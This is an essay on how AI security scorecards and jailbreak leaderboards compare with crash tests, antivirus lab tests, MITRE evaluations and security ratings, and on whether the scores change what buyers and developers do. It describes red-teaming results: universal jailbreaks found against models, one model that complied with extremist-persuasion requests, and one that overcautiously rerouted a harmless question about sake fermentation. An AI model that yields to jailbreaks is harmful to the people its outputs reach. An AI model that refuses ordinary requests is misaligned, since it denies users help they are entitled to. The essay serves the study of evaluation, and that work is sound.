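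Crash testers know better than AI testers what they are imitating. They can choose a speed and an angle from accident records, and decades of research relate the force on a dummy to the injury a person would suffer. AI testers have no similar way to relate an attack success rate to harm. They also face an opponent who adapts. An untested weakness is therefore more dangerous in a model than in a car, because a criminal who finds it can exploit it every time and tell others how, while a RAV4 hits a tree on its weaker side only by chance.

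AI scorecards also lack the injury records that let researchers check the car ratings, and none of the scorecards described here appears to depend on a funder that loses money when an attack succeeds. The car insurers that fund IIHS lose money if it gives a dangerous car a good rating, and save money if an accurate rating leads manufacturers to make safer cars. Cyber insurers would have a similar motive to fund an AI scorecard. Their funding would give the publisher a better incentive than selling guardrails does. It isn't essential, though, since NHTSA's scores also predicted deaths without insurer funding.

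AI scorecards do best on retesting. Their publishers can test a new model within days and add new attacks every month, whereas IIHS took five years to start rating the passenger's side. Testers such as FAR.AI also attack models through the service that customers use, which is like buying a test car from a dealer. But the developer can change the model after the test, whereas a car's structure is fixed once it leaves the factory.

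Constantly changing a test also has drawbacks. IIHS kept its original frontal test from 1995 to 2024, which gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars and gave Farmer 12 years of accident records to study. Few AI models stay on the market that long. Researchers could still pool many models with similar scores, as Kahane pooled cars, but only if a score of 90 meant the same thing every year.

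## What became of earlier ratings of computer security?

Unlike crash testers, raters of computer security face an opponent who studies the test and changes tactics. Outsiders have rated antivirus programs, intrusion detectors, companies' defences and websites for years, often while selling services to the same industry. All four kinds of rating had problems, and some of the fixes would work for AI scorecards too.

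### The antivirus program that customers didn't get

In April 2015, three European laboratories that test antivirus programs accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of cheating. Qihoo's program had four detection engines, the parts that recognise malicious files. According to the laboratories' joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every product Qihoo submitted had an engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on and its own switched off. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that the consumer version relied on Qihoo's own engine, which the laboratories said gave considerably less protection.

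The laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin revoked all of Qihoo's awards for that year. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports Qihoo's defence that all Chinese antivirus companies adjust their software for Western laboratories because Westerners behave differently online. Qihoo also denied sending the testers a different version, and it withdrew from all three laboratories' tests. The denial could be literally true if testers and customers had the same software with different settings, but customers would still have had less protection than the awards implied.

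It can be hard to make sure that the copy being tested is the one ordinary customers get. Qihoo had also put versions with the test settings on seemingly public pages of its website, so a laboratory that downloaded one would have thought it had an ordinary copy. An AI tester who pays for an ordinary account could make the same mistake if most customers use the model through an app with looser filters. A publisher could guard against this by asking a few existing customers to run some of the test prompts and comparing the replies.

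Within a week, the laboratories also censured Tencent, another Chinese company, for gaming performance tests. Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* reports that, according to the testers, Tencent's changes could make its program worse at detecting threats. A developer could similarly make a model less secure by loosening its filters to do well on a test of speed or helpfulness, so it helps to run those tests and security tests on the same configuration.

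The laboratories had commercial ties. AV-Comparatives' *How are you funded?* lists money from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and the University of Innsbruck, and from magazines and private companies that commission tests. The laboratories' joint action made the penalty harder to escape, since a vendor that loses one laboratory's award can usually advertise another's. AI scorecard publishers could likewise agree that if one of them catches a developer submitting a special version of a model, they will all remove that model until they have retested it.

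### A tester in court

CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects companies' computers, sued the American testing company NSS Labs on 10 February 2017 to stop it from publishing a comparison that included CrowdStrike's Falcon product. Three days later a court refused to block publication, and NSS released the results the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017). Falcon did poorly. CrowdStrike said the testing was incomplete and that NSS had obtained the software illegally.

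In September 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include vendors. NSS accused them of conspiring to avoid independent tests. One complaint was that vendors' licences barred customers from testing products without permission, which kept NSS from buying the products legally.

The other complaint concerned AMTSO's testing standard. According to TechTarget, a laboratory that follows the standard has to notify AMTSO and publish a detailed test plan before testing, so that vendors can point out problems. NSS argued that this was like giving vendors the answers in advance.

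A vendor that sees the test plan in advance may notice that the tester has installed its product wrongly, but it may also prepare for the particular attacks. A publisher of AI security scorecards can get the benefit without the risk by announcing its settings and scoring rules before testing and showing the developer the attacks only after the scores are final.

The disputes ended without showing who was right. In May 2019, NSS retracted its result for Falcon as part of a confidential settlement with CrowdStrike, an admission reported in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS dropped its antitrust suit that December. Buyers who had relied on the 2017 comparison learned two years later that one result was wrong, but they received no corrected score.

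AI scorecards could face the same kind of dispute, because most test closed models through accounts that the developer can suspend. A developer could also forbid security tests or the publication of results in its terms of service. A promise not to do so would protect publishers better than a new testing standard would, and large buyers could ask for that promise in their contracts.

### A test in which everyone won

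MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, chose not to name winners in its ATT&CK Evaluations to try to avoid arguments about them. The evaluations test products that monitor a company's computers for signs of a break-in. MITRE copies the methods of a real hacking group, attacks a network on which a vendor has installed its product, and records what the product detected at each step. Vendors volunteer, and the test takes a lot of their staff's time. The US Department of Defense backs the programme, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026).

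MITRE publishes the detailed results without ranking the vendors, so the vendors supply their own interpretations. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, checked CrowdStrike's claim that it had detected 100% of the 2020 attack. The claim counted 20 main steps, which MITRE had divided into 174 substeps:

| What counts | CrowdStrike's result | Share |
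|---|---|---|
| Main steps detected | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Substeps recorded by the product | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Substeps that set off an alarm | 64 of 174 | 37% |

The lowest figure isn't necessarily the fairest, because security staff don't need a separate alarm for every substep, and one timely warning may be enough to stop an attack. But a buyer who saw only "100%" would not have known that the figure needed interpretation. Shen and colleagues found that other vendors made similar claims.

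Vendors could also raise their results by making their products alert staff to almost everything. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that in some earlier rounds, products issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario. In 2024, MITRE therefore began mixing harmless activity into the attacks and publishing the number of alerts. This is the same fix as testing whether an AI model answers harmless requests, and the 2025 results show how useful it is.

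Sophos advertised "100% detection" in that round. According to a footnote, the figure comes from the "configuration change" run, in which vendors may adjust their products after a first attempt. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that Sophos' product generated hundreds of alerts, though some might not have reached users' screens, and that it was one of three products that blocked harmless activity. ESET scored only 66.67% on detection, but its product generated just a handful of alerts in each scenario and, by the company's account, tied for first in blocking attacks. A buyer with a small security team might reasonably prefer ESET.

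An AI scorecard publisher that retests a model after its developer has seen the successful attacks should likewise show both results, with the first as the headline.

### Why large vendors left

The number of vendors in MITRE's main test fell from about 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products.

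In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted that the test took a lot of work but gave further reasons for the vendors' withdrawal. He said that MITRE makes the test harder every year and might have gone too far this time, and that it had stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. A product manager at another vendor pointed to the new count of alerts and the addition of cloud systems, which MITRE had not tested before.

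Critics blamed the marketing. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike itself took part in the 2025 round and used the test in its advertising. It also competes with the three companies that left.

A vendor with a perfect result also has little to gain from a harder test. Palo Alto Networks mentioned in its withdrawal statement that it had detected 100% of the attack techniques in the two previous rounds. It could keep advertising those results if it skipped the 2025 round, whereas competitors could have used a lower score against it. None of the three companies gave this as a reason for withdrawing, and it may not have been one.

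Palo Alto Networks still takes part in outside tests. It joined CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom in PIVOT, a programme that the British laboratory SE Labs announced in September 2026. SE Labs imitates known hacking groups and follows each attack to the end, to distinguish products that stop it from those that only detect it. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, and the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester will be able to examine the evidence before then.

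MITRE has changed its test too. It set up an advisory council in February 2026, and MITRE (2026) promised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results" for that year's round. The move to unified scoring suggests that MITRE no longer thinks publishing raw results is enough. Forrester had found that many security staff struggled to interpret them. A publisher of AI scorecards would probably do best to state one main result and put the details beside it, because otherwise each developer will choose its own headline figure.

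Public AI scorecards can't lose participants as MITRE did, but a developer can decline an outside test of an unreleased model. Publishers of such tests could list the developers they invited and those that refused.

### Companies rated from the outside

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate whole companies instead of products. They scan the internet for publicly visible signs of poor security, such as exposed services and badly configured email, and combine them into a score. Their customers use the scores to check suppliers and price cyber insurance. A company can therefore receive a poor rating it didn't ask or pay for, as a developer can from F5.

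By 2017, rated companies were complaining. JPMorgan's chief information security officer said the raters kept their methods secret, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017). Mistakes were also likely, because a rater has to work out which internet addresses belong to which company. If it attributes someone else's neglected server to the insurer from the first section, the insurer wrongly loses points.

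That year, large companies and the raters agreed on a set of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* gives every rated organisation access to its own rating and the data behind any change in it, and the right to challenge the rating and submit corrections. SecurityScorecard says its correction process is equally open to companies that aren't its customers. Without such access, a rater could charge companies for the chance to correct its mistakes.

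AI developers should have the same right to dispute a score, for example when a tester has used an outdated model or a judge has marked harmless replies as harmful. But disputes alone push scores upward, because nobody complains about a score that is too high. Suppose two models both deserve 70, but errors give one 60 and the other 80. The first developer complains and gets 70, while the second says nothing and keeps 80, so the second model looks 10 points safer. A publisher that accepts disputes should therefore also recheck a random sample of unchallenged scores.

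Security rating companies publish figures as evidence that their scores predict breaches. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them. Bitsight, whose scale runs from 250 to 900, says that organisations rated 400 or below are five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or above. SecurityScorecard says that an organisation with an F is 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as one with an A.

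Both figures come from companies that sell the ratings, and both compare the extremes of the scale, so readers can learn little from them about the difference between a B and a C. Even at the larger ratio, most poorly rated companies would avoid a breach in a typical year. If 1% of companies with an A had a breach, about 14% of those with an F would.

Some academic studies also have links to the industry. In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) used 3.2 billion of Bitsight's measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations, and Jacobs worked for Bitsight. They concluded that outside measurements can help compare organisations' security, but said only that such measurements "may be related" to overall security. In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) found that internet scans often lack data on small and medium-sized companies. They report that the technologies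 visible on a company's website predict breaches well, but Karir works for a risk-analytics firm that could profit from such a method.

Hanad and colleagues also cite a less favourable study by Keskin and colleagues, which compared several raters and found that they disagreed substantially about the same organisations. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) points out that breach records are also patchy, because companies report attacks inconsistently. A company with good monitoring may discover and disclose a breach that a careless one would miss, which would make the ratings look less accurate than they are.

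The evidence suggests that a very bad rating is a useful warning, but it doesn't support precise comparisons. Publishers of AI security scores could start collecting similar evidence by asking companies that use the scores to report incidents confidentially, along with the model's version and how heavily they use it.

Raters also want to tell companies how to improve, but a company that knows exactly how many points each repair would add can work out the secret formula and game the score by making the cheapest repairs with the largest effect. Hanad and colleagues trained a model on 5,188 records from a commercial rater to give approximate answers instead. A publisher of AI scorecards could more simply describe the kind of weakness it found without saying how many points it deducted.

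### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals from organisations that vouched for their treatment of customers. The best known was TRUSTe, which charged a site up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the site's own account of its practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified sites with about half a million popular sites that had no seal. Edelman identified untrustworthy sites using SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware.

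| Popular websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference persisted when he took account of a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses.

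His explanation is adverse selection, where the people who most want something are those who shouldn't get it. A famous bank gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it. A site that floods its users with junk mail gains much more, because the seal may persuade people to enter their addresses. If the certifier checks little and earns a fee only when it grants a seal, dubious sites will apply and get in.

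According to Edelman, a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By his counts, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who understood this would have trusted a site less if it had the seal.

But most visitors didn't know, and the seal had deserved its reputation at first. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. The untrustworthy share of all members rose to 2.2% a year later and 3.4% by January 2006. These figures assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor checked them, so the trend is less certain than the comparison in the table.

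In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe was right that the two organisations measured different things, since its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. But few visitors would have guessed that a site with a "trust" seal could send hundreds of emails a week.

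The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its advertised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, and the final order forbids it from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. A publisher of AI security scorecards could avoid a similar lapse by automatically removing any score it hasn't rechecked within, say, three months.

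Public AI scorecards mostly avoid adverse selection because their publishers choose which models to test. A certificate that developers could apply for would bring the problem back, especially if governments or large companies began to require one. The certifier could reduce the risk by naming the models that failed and by testing well-known models whose developers never applied.

Thorough checks can limit how many applicants a certifier handles, as happened at BBBOnLine, the stricter certifier in Edelman's table. It investigated applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its seal did not attract the wrong applicants, although that result rests on only three untrustworthy sites and could be partly luck. BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. An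 AI certifier would have a much smaller job, since F5's entire test in July 2026 covered 55 models.

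## Have AI scores changed what buyers and developers do?

A security score can reduce harm only if people act on it. In the simplest case, a buyer sees the score, understands it and chooses a different model because of it. Developers that lose customers then make their models harder to attack, and fewer attacks on deployed models succeed.

A scorecard's effect on security incidents can shrink at every step of a buyer's decision. Suppose that 60 out of 100 companies look at a scorecard before choosing a model, 30 of them understand what it measured, and 10 choose differently as a result. If the better choice halves incidents at those 10 companies, incidents across all 100 fall by only 5%. But developers sometimes fix a weakness as soon as a tester reports it, so scorecards could help even if buyers ignored them.

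How much buyers' choices matter also depends on the attack. The victim of a prompt injection attack is usually the company that chose the model, so it benefits directly from choosing a more resistant one. But a person who wants help with a chemical weapon picks the model himself. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out, he will probably try several, so safety depends on the weakest model he can access. Even if nearly every company switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, he could still use Grok 4.5.

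### What buyers do with scores

Most of the evidence that buyers use security scores comes from security vendors. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, quotes Gal Moyal of Noma, one of the firms behind RiskRubric, as saying that Fortune 100 companies were already using such data to challenge their developers' choices of model, but he named no company and gave no figures. John Carberry of Xcape, another security firm, suggested that buyers could refuse any model graded below B for security and privacy. That would be sensible, but he didn't report that any company had done it. Arnault Chazareix of GitGuardian thought RiskRubric was probably better than what most people were doing at the time, "which is nothing".

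Snyk offers some evidence about whether buyers understand scores. When it told customers that a model had an "information disclosure" issue, they asked what that meant and what to do about it, but they began comparing models once it showed them numbers instead. The two scores Snyk gives as examples, however, measure different harms. Snyk now breaks each score down by what the attacker wants, which should make such mistaken comparisons less likely.

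A company can also act on a score without every employee having to understand it. Snyk's Evo software can block models above a customer's risk limit, which is the most direct link between a score and a buyer's choice. Snyk announced the new scores in early August 2026, before their planned release at the end of the month, so it couldn't yet report how many models customers had blocked or what they had used instead.

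Blocking works only on models the software can find. Snyk says most teams it talks to use models they never explicitly chose, because a supplier or a programming tool brought them in. In data from 3,044 organisations, it found about 2.8 unmanaged AI components for every model a team knew about. These components include software libraries and connectors, so the figure doesn't mean that most models are hidden. One team estimated that a complete inventory would take four to five weeks and involve 10 to 12 people. Snyk sells inventory tools, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But if the insurer's email assistant came as part of its office software, the insurer may never have had a choice of model.

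Publishers also warn buyers not to rely on their scores alone. Sambamoorthy and colleagues encourage companies to compare models on Cisco's leaderboard before deploying them, but Cisco says in its disclaimer that the scores are not an endorsement and that it provides the leaderboard "as-is". FAR.AI similarly says that finding no universal jailbreak in its test does not certify a model as secure. These warnings are reasonable, because neither organisation has tested the buyer's own product, but they also leave the buyer responsible if a highly ranked model fails. Buyers could follow the warnings by rejecting models with low scores and running their own test before accepting any other model.

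Governments could write such a rule, as FAR.AI has suggested. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. That process covers what models can do, not how well they resist misuse, and private buyers can't see the classified results.

### The appeal of cheap open-weight models

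Companies continue to adopt models for reasons unrelated to security scores. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that in April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives asked Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor why they had chosen Chinese models. In July the committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. The chairmen acknowledged that American companies might choose Chinese open-weight models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

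DoorDash had given similar reasons. Its AI laboratory said that Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and Claude Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before (Quartz, 2026, citing CNBC). By November, the House chairmen reported that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). That rule would depend on the developer's country, so a better security score wouldn't make a Chinese model eligible.

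Many open-weight models do have weak defences against attack. In July, F5 Labs (2026) wrote that some were catching up on security while others offered nearly the best capabilities "with no guardrails". Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that his organisation tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left these models off its first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them, so DoorDash couldn't have looked up Kimi K2.6 there.

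DoorDash may have considered security when it chose Kimi. It gave Kimi lower-level work, and a model that tidies up restaurant menus for employees has little need to resist jailbreaks, though it would need to resist prompt injection if the menus came from strangers. DoorDash also praised Claude Fable 5, which has some of the best security scores available. The case shows that price and performance influence buyers, but it doesn't show how much a security score would have affected the choice.

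An experiment could cheaply measure whether security scores affect what buyers choose. Researchers could ask purchasing teams to choose among the same models at the same prices, and show the scores to a random half of the teams. If both halves made similar choices, the scores would have had little influence within the experiment.

### How developers responded to FAR.AI

FAR.AI sent its full results to the developers before publishing them in July 2026. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied publicly that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google was constantly improving its safeguards. Jailbreaks do differ in severity, but that doesn't explain why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks that broke Gemini. xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

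Before FAR.AI's results came out, SpaceXAI had described Grok 4.5's safeguards as "high-precision and non-intrusive". It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, two weeks after the results. According to its introduction, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is mainly meant to describe what the model can do. The contents list shows seven pages on coding and one on jailbreaks, although other pages cover refusals and dangerous knowledge. The company cites outside evaluators' results for most of the ability tests, so it evidently sees some value in other people's scores.

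In the introduction, xAI also promises that it will never "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Claude Fable 5 sometimes does fall back. When Gleave asked it how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. Customers notice that kind of caution at once, but they seldom learn that someone else has jailbroken the model. A developer that wants to please them therefore has a reason to keep its filters loose, and a bad security score would outweigh that reason only if it lost the developer enough business.

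Developers also disagree about which weaknesses are urgent. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports what it considers a severe universal jailbreak, one developer may reply that fixing it isn't in its plans, while another treats the same kind of finding as its top priority. A shared measure of severity might reduce these differences. Axios reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to create a benchmark of the consequences of jailbreaks. The benchmark could direct attention to the worst jailbreaks, but the companies creating it would have the same conflict of interest as other model makers that help write tests.

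Developers' responses to published results can differ greatly. An earlier FAR.AI test measured whether models would try to persuade people to accept extreme ideas, such as joining a terrorist group. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that those from OpenAI and Anthropic now almost always refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any jailbreak, and did worse than its predecessor. All three companies could read the original results, so publication alone was not enough to produce an improvement at Google. DeepSeek also left a publicly known weakness in place. *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak written for its previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

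### Improvement after a bad score

Grok has improved a great deal since July. These are its scores on F5's CASI, where higher is better:

| Model | Month in 2026 | CASI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | April | 89.61 |
| Grok 4.3 | July | 16.25 |
| Grok 4.3 | August | 70.28 |
| Grok 4.5 | August | 45.20 |
| Grok 4.7 | November | 93.31 |

PromptArmor's results also suggest that the improvement from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7 is real. But the last two rows alone don't show that FAR.AI prompted it by publishing its results on 29 July. Grok had scored nearly 90 in April, before FAR.AI's leaderboard existed, so xAI may have been restoring safeguards it already knew how to build.

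Grok 4.3's scores are even harder to interpret. Its CASI rose by 54 points between the July and August editions, around the time FAR.AI shared and published its results. xAI might have changed its filters in response to FAR.AI, in response to the score of 16.25 that F5 had just published, or for some other reason. F5 might also have tested the model differently.

Scores also change when the developer does nothing, even for open-weight models, whose parameters stay the same. F5 Labs reported that three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models lost between 11 and 18 points from May to June, with the largest drop from 91.03 to 73.31. A closed model whose score changes by 15 points may therefore not have changed. Models at the bottom of a ranking also tend to score better the next time even if nobody fixes them, because their low scores are often partly due to bad luck. Luck probably doesn't explain a rise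 as large as Grok's, but it could easily explain smaller ones.

The available results for Google can't be compared even in this way, because FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gray Swan tested the newer Gemini 4 Neon and used a different measure.

Work on the best safeguards began before FAR.AI's leaderboard existed. Timm and colleagues trace them to defences that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, and believe that more than a year of improvements followed. They also found no universal jailbreaks in these companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Other public scorecards existed in 2025 and might have helped, but the role of private testing is better documented. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, says that its researchers found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with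 both companies to reduce the risks. OpenAI credits new training techniques for making GPT-6 Astra harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes a programme in which its own staff and outsiders find jailbreaks for the company to fix.

Grok's record in biology shows how a scorecard could get credit for an improvement it didn't cause. Timm and colleagues' expert attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, which did the same or worse in the other four domains. xAI made the biology improvement before FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, but if the launch had fallen between the two models, the improvement would have looked like a response to it. Gleave says developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it and because dangerous questions are easier to tell from harmless ones there.

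A publisher could test how much publicity adds to private reporting by sending developers all its results privately, then publishing those for a randomly chosen half of its attack techniques. If models later improved more against the published half, publicity would be the likely reason. Four developers are too few for a random comparison between companies, but FAR.AI has 67 attack techniques to divide. The test would work best if defending against one technique did little to stop the others.

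### A study of real incidents

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares AI security scores with attacks on the companies that use the models. Public reports of incidents seldom include the details such a study would need. Snyk mentions a company with an urgent incident caused by a model, and a global bank where a similar problem reached the chief executive, but it doesn't name the models. Gleave cites Cambridge research finding that the terrorist group Boko Haram had taught its members to jailbreak AI models. That is good evidence that real attackers use jailbreaks, but measuring the value of a score would also require knowing how often each model refused such attempts.

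A simple study would compare two groups of companies that use AI equally, one with high-scoring models and one with low-scoring models. If the scores made no difference, each recorded incident would have a 50% chance of coming from the low-scoring group. If low-scoring models had twice the incident rate, the chance would be two in three. The approximate number of incidents needed to tell these apart is:

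n = ((1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2))² ≈ 68

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm risk of at most 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate. An exact calculation gives a slightly larger number of incidents, about 75. The researchers would then look for at least 47 of the 75 in the low-scoring group. They would see that result about 80% of the time if that group's rate were doubled, and a split that uneven, in either direction, less than 5% of the time if the rates were equal.

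The study could need thousands of companies to observe 75 incidents. If 1% of companies with high-scoring models and 2% of those with low-scoring models had an incident each year, it would need to follow 2,500 companies in each group for a year. If companies disclosed only one incident in five, it would need 12,500 in each group. Detecting a smaller difference would take more incidents, about 200 if the rate were 50% higher in the low-scoring group and nearly 1,000 if it were 20% higher.

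Secrecy can also bias the result. Suppose the high-scoring group really has 25 incidents and the low-scoring group has 50. If companies that choose secure models are also better at noticing and reporting attacks, they might report 80% of their incidents while the others report 40%. The researchers would then record 20 incidents in each group and conclude that the scores made no difference.

The companies might also use the models for different work. A coding agent that can run commands gives an attacker more opportunities than a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. Guardrails could also hide a difference between the models. If companies with low-scoring models bought filters that stopped half of the successful attacks, the study would correctly find the same number of incidents in both groups. But a company without a filter would be wrong to conclude that the choice of model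 didn't matter.

Random assignment would remove most of these differences. The insurer could send each incoming email to one of two models at random, with the same guardrails around both. It could also plant fake customer records that trigger an alarm if anyone tries to use them, so fewer thefts would go unnoticed. One insurer would probably see too few successful attacks, so several companies would have to pool their results. They would also have to work quickly, because developers replace models within months. Few companies would agree to use a model they knew to be weak, so the study would compare fairly good models with very good ones, where the difference is hardest to detect.

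A cyber insurer could more easily start by asking on its claim form which model was involved, what the model was doing and which guardrails were switched on. It already learns about incidents its customers keep from the public, because they have to report them to make a claim. To compare claim rates, it would also have to ask customers who made no claim which models they used and how much.
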